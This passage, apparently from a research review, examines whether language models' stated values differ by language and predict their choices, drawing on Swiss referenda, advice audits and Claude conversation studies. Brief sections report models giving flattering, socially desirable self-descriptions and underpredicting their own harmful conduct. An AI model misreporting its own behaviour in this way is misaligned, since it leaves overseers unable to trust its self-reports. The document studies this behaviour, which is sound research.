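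Farid and colleagues tried to trace moral answers back to training text, using OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. For answers in Chinese, 89 percent of the matching web documents were in Chinese, and for answers in Spanish, 85 percent were in Spanish. These figures don't show that the model draws on each language's own moral outlook, because their search tool looks for identical strings of words, and a string of Chinese words will mostly occur in Chinese documents. The researchers also say that a match doesn't show that a document caused the answer.

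Other results from the same study suggest that moral reasoning varies less between languages than the verdicts do. In one Qwen model's explanations, reasoning about consequences was the most common type in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties was.

None of these studies has tested individualism the way Waight and colleagues tested Chinese politics. A comparable experiment would train a model further on, for example, family advice columns in one language, then test its answers about parents, work and independence in several languages. Until someone does this, different opinions in the training text remain a plausible but undemonstrated cause of differences in general values.

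### Comparison with bilingual people

Bilingual people's answers can also depend on the language of the question, as in the earlier mental health study. In *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), Albert Costa and colleagues found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they read the moral dilemma in a foreign language.

Bilingual people and models have both learned each of their languages from different sources. If a respondent of either kind gives a different answer when the language changes, that does not prove it has two separate sets of values, because it may be giving more weight to different considerations.

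The explanation for Costa's result probably doesn't apply to language models. Psychologists often suggest that people feel weaker emotions in a foreign language than in their native one, which would apply to any language learned later in life. If models had a general foreign-language effect, with English as their "native" language, Portuguese should have changed their answers much more than it did.

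People also have experiences outside the texts they read. A bilingual person from Xinjiang can compare a newspaper's account with what happened to relatives, while a language model can compare it only with other texts. A person who supported sanctions in one interview and opposed them in the next would probably notice the contradiction, but a model can't when each question comes in a separate conversation.

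In an ordinary survey, people who choose to be interviewed in Spanish may differ from those who choose English in age, education or time spent in the country, and those differences can look like an effect of language. Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model by asking the same model the question in both languages, but they still have to show that the two versions mean the same thing.

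## Concrete choices: whether stated positions predict decisions and advice

Most of the results so far concern stated positions, which matter to users mainly if they also predict what a model will choose or recommend. Researchers have tested this by giving the same models a questionnaire and a set of decisions. Economists call the questionnaire answers stated preferences and the choices revealed preferences.

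Psychologists have long documented a "value-action gap" in people too, for example between what they say about the environment and what they do about it. Sometimes the wording of a question contributes to such a gap. In the pilot for *LKValues* (2026), a survey in Sri Lanka, many respondents rated "political freedom" as not very important when a question named it, but supported it more strongly when a question described a situation. The researchers think the term was unfamiliar. A gap between a rating and a choice therefore doesn't prove that a person or a model is acting against their values.

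### A policy questionnaire and 48 referenda

The most detailed comparison uses Swiss politics. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the questions from Smartvote, an online tool that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house. Barmettler also told nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 proposals that the Swiss voted on between March 2021 and March 2026, giving them the official summary of each. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98 percent of the German summaries, which left eight models to compare with the parties' official recommendations.

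On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and less with parties further to the right. For each model, Barmettler calculated the rank correlation between the parties' left-to-right order and its agreement with them. A correlation of −1 would mean that agreement fell with every step to the right. The correlation averaged −0.77 across the eight models on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referenda.

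Most of the models agreed most with The Centre or the neighbouring liberal party, the FDP. A peak just right of the middle produces a mildly positive correlation, so the positive figure doesn't mean that the models voted with the right. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower on the referenda than on the questionnaire, while agreement with the FDP was only 6 points lower.

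All eight models shifted in the same direction, which doesn't look like chance (p = 0.008, the lowest value this test can give with eight models). The small sample matters more for another of Barmettler's findings, that a model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which side it took in the referenda. The correlation was −0.25, but a study of eight models could miss even a fairly strong link.

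The change from four answer options to two can't explain the shift either. Smartvote scores "yes" as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0, and Barmettler's measure of agreement falls with the square of the difference. Suppose a model answers "rather yes", one party "yes" and another "rather no". The model's agreement is 94 percent with the first party and 75 percent with the second. On a ballot with only yes and no, the figures would be 100 and 0, which widens the gap between the parties but keeps their order.

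A more serious problem is that the models may remember the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of Swiss voters on 47 of the 48 proposals, including 12 of the 13 closest. Barmettler checked whether models matched the results less often on votes held after their release, and found no significant drop. But the two models for which the paper gives figures had only eight such votes each. The check also provides almost no evidence about GPT-5.4, which was released in March 2026, the month of the last votes.

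Barmettler argues that memorising referendum results couldn't have moved the models towards the centre, because a result doesn't determine which party's position a vote matches. But the centre parties usually recommend the winning side in Swiss referenda, so a model that only repeated the results would look centrist.

The biggest weakness is that the questionnaire and the referenda cover different policies, so a model could keep the same opinions and still agree with different parties. The contrast between "abstract" and "concrete" is also weaker than the paper suggests. One Smartvote question is about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The models also saw arguments for and against each Smartvote proposal, while the main referendum comparison used short summaries without those arguments.

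Barmettler prefers the explanation that models become cautious about change when they see a specific bill. Left-wing parties back more changes, so a model that rejects most proposals will often disagree with those parties, even if it shares their aims. This explanation fits Grok and Mistral well. Grok voted no on 94 percent of the proposals and Mistral on 83 percent, each at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. But the other six models didn't depart significantly from an even split between yes and no, so general caution can't account for their shift. Testing the explanation properly would require asking about the same bill in both forms.

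### The same ballot in four languages

Switzerland publishes its referendum booklets in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. The table shows how often each model gave the same answer in all four languages, and how often it answered yes in each.

| Model | Same answer in all four | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
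| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Qwen and Grok are equally consistent, at 83 percent. But Grok nearly always votes no, so its four answers would match on about 61 percent of the proposals by chance, compared with 12 percent for Qwen. Qwen's result is therefore much stronger evidence that a model judges each proposal the same way in every language.

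Llama voted yes on 94 percent of the proposals in Italian. Since the proposals came from both left and right, a habit of saying yes in Italian explains this better than a political outlook does. Mistral's 82 percent yes share in Romansh also partly reflects refusals, since the model refused 42 percent of the Romansh questions and the figure counts only the answers it gave. Counting refusals as no would lower the share to about 48 percent, still far above its 17 percent in German.

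French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss often vote differently, so their votes can be used to test whether models' answers vary by language in the same way. The differences between the models' French and German answers were not significantly correlated with the differences between the cantons' votes (−0.23), although 48 votes are too few to rule out a weak link. Each vote's title stayed in German in every version, so full translation might have changed the answers more.

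Refusals depended on both the language and the amount of information. Gemini refused 98 percent of the short German questions, but only 54 percent of the Romansh ones and 13 percent of those that included the full booklet. Grok refused more often when the question included more information, particularly in French. Whether citizens get an answer about a referendum may therefore depend on the language they ask in.

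### Ratings and choices on the same values

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the subject the same by using one list, Schwartz's ten basic values, for both the ratings and the choices. Five American and five Chinese models, mostly from 2025, rated how much they resembled the people in 40 short portraits. They then answered multiple-choice questions about 3,000 requests for advice posted on Reddit. Each question offered four actions, each written by GPT-4o or Qwen 2.5 to express a different value. A model's score for a value was the share of questions in which it chose the action expressing that value.

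The ratings and choices correlated at only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 Americans who did both tasks. The researchers see a gap between knowing and doing in both groups. But each correlation is based on only ten values, so both could easily have arisen by chance. The study can't show that models are less consistent than people, or even that ratings and choices are related in either group.

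The choices themselves were nearly identical, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair of models and between the average model and the average person. One likely reason is that some of the actions were better advice than others. In one example, a separated parent complains that the father plans to take their three-year-old to his new partner's house without discussing it first. The parent could insist on being consulted, suggest a meeting to go over their agreement, focus on the fun the boy will have, or remind the father of family traditions. Many people would suggest the meeting, whatever their values. If actions written to express power or tradition often make poor advice, both models and people will avoid them for that reason.

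Individual people seemed far more varied than models, with correlations between pairs of people ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this variety is noise, because each person saw a given value in only about 43 questions, while most models answered all 15,000. The researchers planned for errors of up to 15 percentage points in each person's results.

*Knowing But Not Doing* also tested the portraits in Chinese. Each model's ratings in the two languages correlated at 0.95 or higher, which supports earlier evidence that language changes general values less than it changes answers about Chinese politics. However, the researchers tested the choices only in English.

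Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, used more closely matched ratings and choices. They asked seven models, now mostly outdated, whether they agreed with each of 56 values in a particular setting, such as work in India. The models then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. The settings covered 12 countries and 11 topics. They describe the mismatch between the models' ratings and choices as substantial.

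Its main measure, the F1 score, makes the match look worse than it was. The researchers based the score on the values a model rejected, which were only 20 to 30 percent of the total. A model's two answers conflicted in 14 to 19 percent of cases. If a model agreed 75 percent of the time in each task and its two answers were unrelated, they would conflict in 37.5 percent of cases. The stated positions therefore helped predict the choices.

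Some of the conflicts may also come from how the researchers labelled the actions. When the setting was work in India, one model rejected "social power" but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and hold everyone to its deadlines. The researchers counted this as a wish to dominate, but a manager might do the same just to finish a project.

### Permission not to choose

Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o stopped ranking lives by nationality once it could answer "No preference". In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied how such an option affects the match between stated and revealed preferences. They tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, taken from principles that AI companies have published.

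To get a stated ranking, they asked each model, for every pair of values, which should take priority. To get a revealed ranking, they gave each model 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions. The chosen action counted as a win for all the values behind it, and the rejected action as a loss for its values. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings under three sets of rules.

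| Question about values | Dilemma | Match between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "it depends" | Must choose | Clearly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "it depends" | May answer "equal" or "it depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

A neutral option in the question about values reduces noise in the ranking. Without one, a model with no settled priority between privacy and respect must still choose, and its choice may depend on the wording. When the model answers "it depends", the researchers leave that pair out and rank the values using only the pairs where it chooses one over the other.

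Offering the same neutral option in the dilemmas has a different effect because many models choose it most of the time. Some Mistral models chose it for nearly every dilemma, which left few decisions from which to build a ranking. A correlation near zero doesn't mean these models contradicted themselves. A model that always answered "it depends" to both kinds of question would be consistent but have no rankings to compare. For such a model, the share of neutral answers is more informative than the correlation.

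The 0.7 for Llama therefore describes what the model does when it must act on one of two options. That is useful for predicting its behavior in a system that allows only those options, but a poorer guide to a conversation, where the model can ask for details or set out both sides. The scoring also adds some uncertainty, because when honesty and fairness both support the chosen action, it credits both with a win even if only one influenced the choice.

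Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking into its instructions and telling the model to follow it. A few models then matched their stated ranking better, but many matched it less well, including all the Claude models.

### Why a scenario is still partly a questionnaire

When a model is asked to choose an action in a scenario, the researcher still decides which facts to mention, which actions to offer and which value each action represents. Researchers often describe these choices as behaviour, although the model only names an option and nothing happens as a result.

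Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, rewrote the questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map as dilemmas to avoid refusals and evasive answers. For example, a question about how important religion is became one about whether the model supports a company's possible move to replace religious holidays with holidays its staff can choose. When the researchers put the original questions to three small models, 40 percent of Qwen's answers were 5 or 6 out of 10, and Llama refused up to 30 percent of the time.

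The dilemma may not measure the same thing as the original question. A devout Hindu in a mostly Christian country might welcome choosing their own holidays, and an atheist might oppose the change because they like having the same days off as their friends. Dang and colleagues checked this by giving both versions to 65 people in Vietnam. The direct answers predicted the choices on six of the ten topics. The study did not establish a link for the other four, though a larger sample might have revealed one.

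In the dilemmas, all three models looked more secular and more inclined to self-expression than in the direct questions. The scoring may have caused some of that shift, because it treats certainty about a choice as strength of opinion. Dang and colleagues convert the probability that a model picks one of two options into a score on the survey's scale. If a model has a 90 percent chance of picking the more permissive option in a dilemma about abortion, it scores 9.1 out of 10. A person who would make the same choice nine times out of ten might hold only a moderate view and answer 7.

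In other studies, the available options make it hard to act on the stated principle. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) asked three models, now outdated, whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. In the matching scenario, a nurse walks into the room, and the model must choose "she" or "he" for the next sentence. A model following the principle would probably write "they", but that isn't an option. The paper also asked whether people care more about looks than money in a partner, then had the model choose a partner itself. Because the question is about people in general, a model could answer it correctly and still choose differently without contradicting itself.

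Xu and colleagues built their dilemmas about Chinese values around actions to replace agree-or-disagree questions, but the support scores described earlier are still based on ratings. Models rated how much an action was like their own choice on a scale from 0 to 4.

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), choices have consequences because the 20 models tested, from ten companies, have to do the tasks they pick. All 20 had similar preferences, and among questions they favoured explaining concepts and solving technical problems. This is closer to behaviour than naming option A or B, but it shows which work models prefer and provides little evidence about values such as family duty. A comparable test of family duty would have to let a model carry out a decision that affects someone's family.

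### Asking models to predict their own conduct

An easier approach would be to ask a model what it would do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) checked how well this works using nine existing tests of conduct, on topics such as discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They measured this rate in each of several academic subjects, then asked the model to predict it for each one.

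Across the nine tests, the models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would never give in to an objection, whatever the subject. Other ways of predicting worked better:

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with conduct |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given only an outline of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model describes itself after seeing its own results in other situations | 0.19 |
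| The model describes itself after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model sees the exact questions but describes capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models see the exact questions and describe themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured conduct | 0.53 |

Models given the exact questions predicted their own conduct no more accurately when they described themselves than when they described AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models' predictions draw on general information about how AI assistants behave, with little that is specific to the model itself. The models' answers were more flattering when they described themselves. Models given only an outline predicted rates of harmful conduct 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The larger and newer models in the study were not detectably better at predicting their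 own conduct.

None of the nine tests measures a value such as individualism, and a view on unpaid internships is not a prediction of how anyone will behave. The result is more relevant to Schwartz's portraits, for which the model rates how much a person is like it. If models answer from a shared idea of what an AI assistant is like, that could help explain why most of the models in *Knowing But Not Doing* gave such similar ratings.

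### Advice to people in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, April 2026) audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by asking for advice on ten personal dilemmas, which the models answered in their own words. In one, a husband expects his wife to give up her career. In another, an eldest child with ageing parents has a job offer abroad. Two other language models rated each piece of advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

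The prompts were in English or the local language, and they either named no country or included a sentence such as "I am from India". Comparing the two conditions that name the country isolates the effect of language. Using the local language lowered Claude's score by 0.14 points, towards collectivism, and raised Gemini's by the same amount. GPT-5.4's rise of 0.09 points was not statistically significant.

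These effects are small. Each score is the average of two whole-number ratings, so a shift of 0.14 could come from one rater changing its mark by one point on fewer than a third of the replies. The shifts also go in opposite directions, as they did on the personality test, which is evidence against the idea that each language brings one cultural outlook with it.

Naming the country seemed to matter more. It made all three models' advice more collectivist than their advice in English with no country named. But each model gave only ten replies without a country, and Claude's margin of error includes zero. The raters' instructions also named the user's country, so raters may have judged similar advice differently depending on the country. The comparison between languages avoids this problem because the country is the same in both versions.

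The audit's main claim is that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values, with the gap largest in Nigeria and reversed in Japan. This claim depends on converting national averages from the World Values Survey to the same 1-to-5 scale, and the conversion can't be right. India scores exactly 1.00 on women's careers and Japan exactly 5.00 on divorce, which under the method described would require everyone surveyed in each country to have given the most extreme answer.

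The audit also seems to have used the wrong survey questions. In its figures, Americans and Germans accept divorce less than South Koreans do, and slightly less than Indians do. But question 45, which it uses for divorce, is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Question 71, which it uses for deference to authority, is about confidence in the government. Japan's top score for accepting divorce therefore means only that few Japanese people want more respect for authority. The gaps between the advice and local values, including the reversal in Japan, are not usable evidence.

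The ratings of the advice don't depend on the survey. Both raters also scored how strongly the advice supported personal autonomy. Jeripity Venkata analysed only one rater's scores, because the other's stayed close to neutral. In the scores analysed, each model averaged between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5. But most of the dilemmas invite advice that supports autonomy, because the users say what they want. The student hates the degree their parents chose, the wife doesn't want to give up her career, and the person with anxiety has a doctor's recommendation to see a therapist. A model that supports them may be responding to their wishes or to the medical advice rather than expressing a preference for individualism.

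*Whose Norms?* (2026) suggests that the task makes a large difference. It made models choose between following the local culture and allowing a personal preference. The share of answers that allowed the preference ranged from 0.8 to 34.2 percent across model families, so even the most permissive family usually favored following the culture. The scenarios differ from those in the audit, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a researcher who had only one of them could call models strongly individualist or strongly conformist, depending on which one it was.

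Reversing the audit's dilemmas would help show whether a model favours individualism or mainly supports what the user wants. In the reversed versions, the user would want to accept the arranged marriage or stay at home with their parents, while friends urged them to put themselves first. A model that favours individualism should side with the friends, and one that mainly supports the user's wishes should side with the user in both versions.

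## Everyday answers and real conversations: values that show when nobody asks about them

Researchers who write a dilemma decide in advance which values will conflict. Two other study designs start from questions people asked for their own reasons. In one, researchers calculate how likely a model is to give each of several prepared replies to a real query. In the other, they look for values in hundreds of thousands of conversations between users and Claude.

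### Scoring replies to real queries

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight freely downloadable models two versions of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire and two of a Big Five personality test. They then measured the same values and traits in everyday replies using Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real queries with five possible replies to each. The queries come from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby.

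The dataset's value tags are based on responses from 681 people rather than its makers' own judgment of each reply. These people rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking and filled in the 21-portrait questionnaire. A reply got a "tradition" tag, for example, if people who cared more about tradition also tended to identify more with the reply (a correlation of at least 0.30).

The models never saw the five replies as options. Song and colleagues gave each model the query and calculated how probable each reply was as its answer. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which soon becomes tiny, so researchers add up the logarithms instead. If a reply has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is 0.01 and its log-probability is −4.6. The closer this number is to zero, the likelier the reply. The score for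 a value *c* is:

score(c) = average over queries of [average of log P(reply | query) over the replies tagged *c*]

Suppose only two queries have replies tagged "benevolence". The first has two such replies, with log-probabilities of −100 and −120, and the second has one, with −150. The query averages are −110 and −150, and benevolence's score is the mean of those, −130. Averaging within each query first stops a query with several tagged replies from counting more than the others.

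Each method ranks the ten values for each model. The rankings from the 40-portrait and 21-portrait questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.74. The ranking from the replies had an average correlation of only 0.31 with the longer questionnaire and 0.28 with the shorter one. For individual models, the correlation between the replies and the longer questionnaire ranged from 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B to −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B.

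The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the shorter questionnaire is an abridged version of the longer one. Many of their items are nearly the same, so their results should be similar.

The figure of about 0.3 also depends on how the researchers treat length. Every extra token lowers a reply's total, so an 80-token reply scores lower than a 60-token one even if its tokens are just as predictable. When Song and colleagues used the average per token instead, the correlations fell to −0.04 and −0.16. The replies match the questionnaires poorly with either method.

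The two methods agree on some values, such as benevolence, which was among the top three for every model on the longer questionnaire and among the top two in the replies. They differ most consistently on power, which came last on the questionnaire for seven of the eight models but between third and ninth in the replies. Length could explain part of this too, since all the models scored the same replies.

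### Items that reveal what they test

The usual evidence that a model has stable values is that it gives similar answers to items about the same value. On the 40 portraits, the value an item measures explained 53 percent of the variation in a model's ratings, while grouping the items at random explained 23 percent. In the everyday replies, the value explained no more of the variation than random grouping did.

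Song and colleagues think this is because it is easy to tell what questionnaire items test. An item about having "a forgiving nature" is practically a description of agreeableness. When they asked models whether an item measured a given value, the average F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.69 for the 40 portraits and only 0.09 for the everyday queries and replies. A model that recognises the value can give consistent, flattering answers regardless of what it would do elsewhere. However, the tags on the replies come from fairly weak correlations, so a human reader might not recognise the values either. The study reports no human scores for this task.

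To test the explanation directly, the researchers rewrote all 84 items of the two longer questionnaires to describe behavior without naming the value or trait. For example, wanting to be rich became wanting a bank balance that grows every year, and being talkative became continuing to talk after everyone else has run out of things to say.

| | Values, original | Values, rewritten | Personality, original | Personality, rewritten |
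|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by what the item measures | 53% | 43% | 49% | 24% |
| Same figure with random grouping | 23% | 23% | 9% | 9% |
| Correlation with everyday replies | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

The personality result is convincing, since consistency fell in all eight models. For values it fell in only five, and the average drop could be due to chance (p = 0.078). The rewriting may have been too mild, because the models still recognised the values almost as well as before (F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.63).

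The new wording probably didn't make the items worse measures, because that should have weakened their match with the everyday replies, and the match improved. It was a possibility because one item about conformity now describes someone who waits at a red light at an empty junction at three in the morning, which even an obedient person might find silly.

Post-training seems to strengthen the effect. In four models the researchers could compare before and after instruction tuning, tuning raised the explained variation from 42 to 61 percent on the original portraits and left it at 45 percent on the rewritten ones. Four models are too few to be sure, but the pattern suggests tuned models respond more strongly to values they can easily recognise.

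*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found that questionnaires about different subjects partly measure the same response habits. Across 50 models and 45 questionnaires, a single component explained 47.1 percent of the variation in scores. This component partly reflects how readily a model agrees with statements about feelings and bodily experiences, and partly how socially desirable the statements are. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) proposes making models choose between statements that are about equally desirable, so that neither answer is obviously more flattering.

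Song and colleagues also assigned seven of the models personas that differed in sex, age, politics or education. On the longer questionnaire, the personas changed the models' values much as values differ between such groups in the European Social Survey, with an average similarity of 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the everyday replies, the similarity was −0.03. None of the personas had a nationality, but the result suggests that a model given an Egyptian persona may not answer ordinary requests as an Egyptian would, even if it fills in a questionnaire much as Egyptians do.

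### The same comparison in people

A gap between a model's questionnaire answers and its everyday replies means more if people don't show the same gap. Song and colleagues therefore checked whether people's questionnaire answers predicted which replies they identified with, and had other people assign the tags. The answers were only slightly predictive. For values, the correlation was 0.06 after allowing for differences between replies and between raters, so the answers explained less than half a percent of the remaining variation.

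This figure isn't comparable with the models' 0.3, because it comes from single ratings by individuals, while the models' figure comes from rankings of averages. The tasks also differed, since people judged whether a displayed reply resembled their thinking, while the researchers calculated how likely a model was to write it. The check shows that people's questionnaire answers and their judgments of the replies have something in common, but not that people are more consistent than models.

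A larger limitation is that a model might never write any of the five prepared replies. The researchers had each model write ten of its own replies to every query, then ranked all fifteen by probability. The best prepared reply had a median rank of fourth, which is reassuring. But for both Gemma models the median was eleventh, below all ten of the model's own replies. Gemma's scores therefore depend on which prepared replies are least unlikely, and the replies it would actually write could express different values.

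### Free replies to survey topics

Letting a model write its own advice avoids this problem, but someone then has to interpret the text. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 World Values Survey items to Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, both as survey questions and as requests for advice. For example, the item on whether homosexuality is justifiable became a message from a parent whose son has just come out and whose own parents disapprove. The same model then rated each piece of advice on the survey's scale. A person independently rated 40 of the replies and gave almost the same scores.

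Adding a sentence that named the user's country hardly changed the position the advice supported. Across 12 countries, the average shift was about a tenth of a standard deviation. Three quarters of the comparisons with survey data showed no change, and 60 percent of the changes were towards opinion in the named country. Claude left the matter to the user's own culture or values in only 3.5 percent of replies.

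Jeripity Venkata found a larger shift, with all three models giving more collectivist advice when the country was named. The two studies used different Claude models and covered mostly different topics. A model may well adapt its advice about living with one's parents but not its advice about equal rights. In Pourdavood's study, Claude took a clear side in 80 percent of replies on gender and family but in only 13 percent of those on contested moral questions such as abortion.

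### Claude in 20 languages

The study of real conversations grew out of *Values in the Wild*, which analysed a week of Claude traffic from February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since replaced, wrote most of the replies. Huang and colleagues identified 3,307 distinct values in 308,210 conversations that called for judgement rather than facts. The most common values concerned good service, such as helpfulness, professionalism and clarity.

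They also found that the values depended heavily on the task and the user. Requests for relationship advice brought out "healthy boundaries", and discussions of past controversies brought out "historical accuracy". When users stressed authenticity, Claude often did too. A simple comparison of Claude's values across languages would therefore pick up differences in what people ask for.

In July 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up, *Claude's values across models and languages*. The researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339 and sampled 309,815 conversations, divided equally among three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages most common on Claude.ai. A Claude model marked each value as present or absent in every conversation. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so the researchers could control for them.

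Without these controls, a difference in topic can look like a difference between languages. Suppose, for example, that Claude is warm in 80 percent of conversations about relationships and 30 percent of those about business, whatever the language. If half of the Hindi conversations but only a tenth of the Russian ones are about relationships, and the rest are about business, Claude will be warm in 55 percent of the Hindi conversations and 35 percent of the Russian ones. Comparing the two languages within each topic removes the gap.

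The researchers then grouped values that tend to occur together into four axes. A conversation's position on an axis depends on which end's values Claude expressed more.

| Axis | Typical values at the first end | Typical values at the second end | Languages leaning most to the first end | Languages leaning most to the second end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic | English |
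| Warmth or rigor | Encouragement, positive framing | Accuracy, transparency | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance | English | Arabic |
| Candor or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Getting results, optimization | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude's answers differed most between languages in warmth and rigor. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more polite and playful and more often praised the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Someone who asks in Hindi for feedback on a business plan may therefore think better of it than someone who asks in Russian.

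### How much the axes capture

The four axes together capture 15 percent of the variation in Claude's values that remains after the controls, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. This is not the share of the variation that language explains. If the 339 values varied equally and independently, any four axes would capture only about 1 percent, so the axes do reflect a real pattern. But they leave out most of the variation, and a value can differ between languages without affecting any of the four.

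A model's average is also a poor predictor of any single conversation. No model's average was more than 0.24 standard deviations from the overall mean on any axis. The largest gap between two models was 0.38 standard deviations, between Opus 4.7, which leaned towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6, which leaned towards deference. If the positions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the models did not differ.

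A more serious concern is that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned the labels, according to The Decoder. If it labels ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth, Claude will seem warmer in Hindi even when it gives the same reply. The researchers tested for this by translating 800 conversations into eight languages, because a translated conversation should keep its labels. They could not rule out some remaining bias.

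*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* gives an idea of how large such errors can be. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the more consistent models across languages, but its accuracy at judging values still differed by up to about 12 percentage points between its best and worst languages. If languages lie as close together on the axes as the models do, such errors could explain some of the differences.

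The controls have limits too. Two requests for feedback on a business plan count as the same task even if one comes from a nervous student and the other from an investor. People who use Claude in Hindi may differ from those who use it in Russian in age, profession or tone, and Anthropic lists such traits among the possible influences it has yet to study. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), which compares the values in AI-written and human debates, treats its comparison of Chinese and English as exploratory because the topics and datasets differed along with the language.

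In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same 600 requests for advice from an online forum in 13 languages, so differences between users played no part. They compared each model's replies in each language, translated into English, with English replies that the model wrote as a "native speaker" of that language.

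The two methods produced different advice. In one example, a user complains that a boyfriend answers all criticism by saying he didn't mean it. Writing in Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested a gentle reply about improving the relationship. Writing in English as a Korean speaker, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility. Across the study, the personas used more friendly words but attended less to the other person's feelings. They also chose confrontation more often when the models had to pick a course of action.

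Some of the difference in tone could come from translating only one set of replies. Won and Hu also stress that their results describe ways of prompting a model, not real language communities, because they didn't compare the advice with what native speakers would say. Still, like Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's questionnaires, the study gives a reason not to treat a persona as a substitute for the language itself.

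### Why this doesn't settle the survey findings

The axes mostly describe the manner of a reply, so warmth in Hindi and rigor in English don't establish that Claude is more collectivist in one language and more individualist in the other. Suppose a woman asks in Hindi whether to give up her job and move back home to care for her mother. Claude could warmly praise her devotion or warmly encourage her to keep the career she has worked for, and a rigorous reply could also favour either choice. Her question is close to the survey item on children's duty to care for an ill parent, but Claude's position on the warmth axis doesn't show which answer it gave.

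For this reason, the Anthropic study neither confirms nor refutes the finding that models' answers resemble those of rich Western countries. It didn't measure how far Claude's responses are from public opinion in India or Russia, and its axes don't cover religion, family duty or obedience. Claude could be much warmer in Hindi and still advise people in every language to put themselves first, or give different advice about parents in different languages with the same warmth.

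The controls make the two kinds of evidence even harder to compare. If Hindi speakers mention family duty more often and Claude takes up the values users mention, its replies in Hindi will also mention family duty more often. Controlling for users' values removes that difference to isolate what Claude adds, even though those users did receive advice that gave weight to family duty. A survey prompt has no user whose values a model could take up, so it can't detect this adaptation either.

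A more direct test would use the same conversations but compare individual values, such as respect for parents or personal independence, within one kind of request. For example, researchers could take every conversation in which someone asks whether to live near an ageing parent and count how often Claude favours each choice in each language. To link the result to the surveys, they would also need to ask people in those countries what they would advise.

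### How far values should vary by language

Even a perfect measurement wouldn't show whether the differences are a fault. Negru and colleagues regard moderate differences between a model's English and Chinese answers as normal, and call it "potentially concerning" that most of their comparisons showed none. They worry that models give everyone the same cultural profile. Jeripity Venkata similarly argues that models' advice could gradually push users in collectivist societies towards values that don't fit their surroundings.

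Pourdavood contrasts this pluralist view with a universalist one, which holds that everyone should get advice based on the same principles of equality and personal autonomy. Pluralists reply that good advice depends on what will happen to the person who follows it. Someone whose family would cut them off for refusing a marriage needs different practical help from someone whose family would accept it. But a model can adapt its advice to these consequences without changing its position on whether people should be free to refuse.

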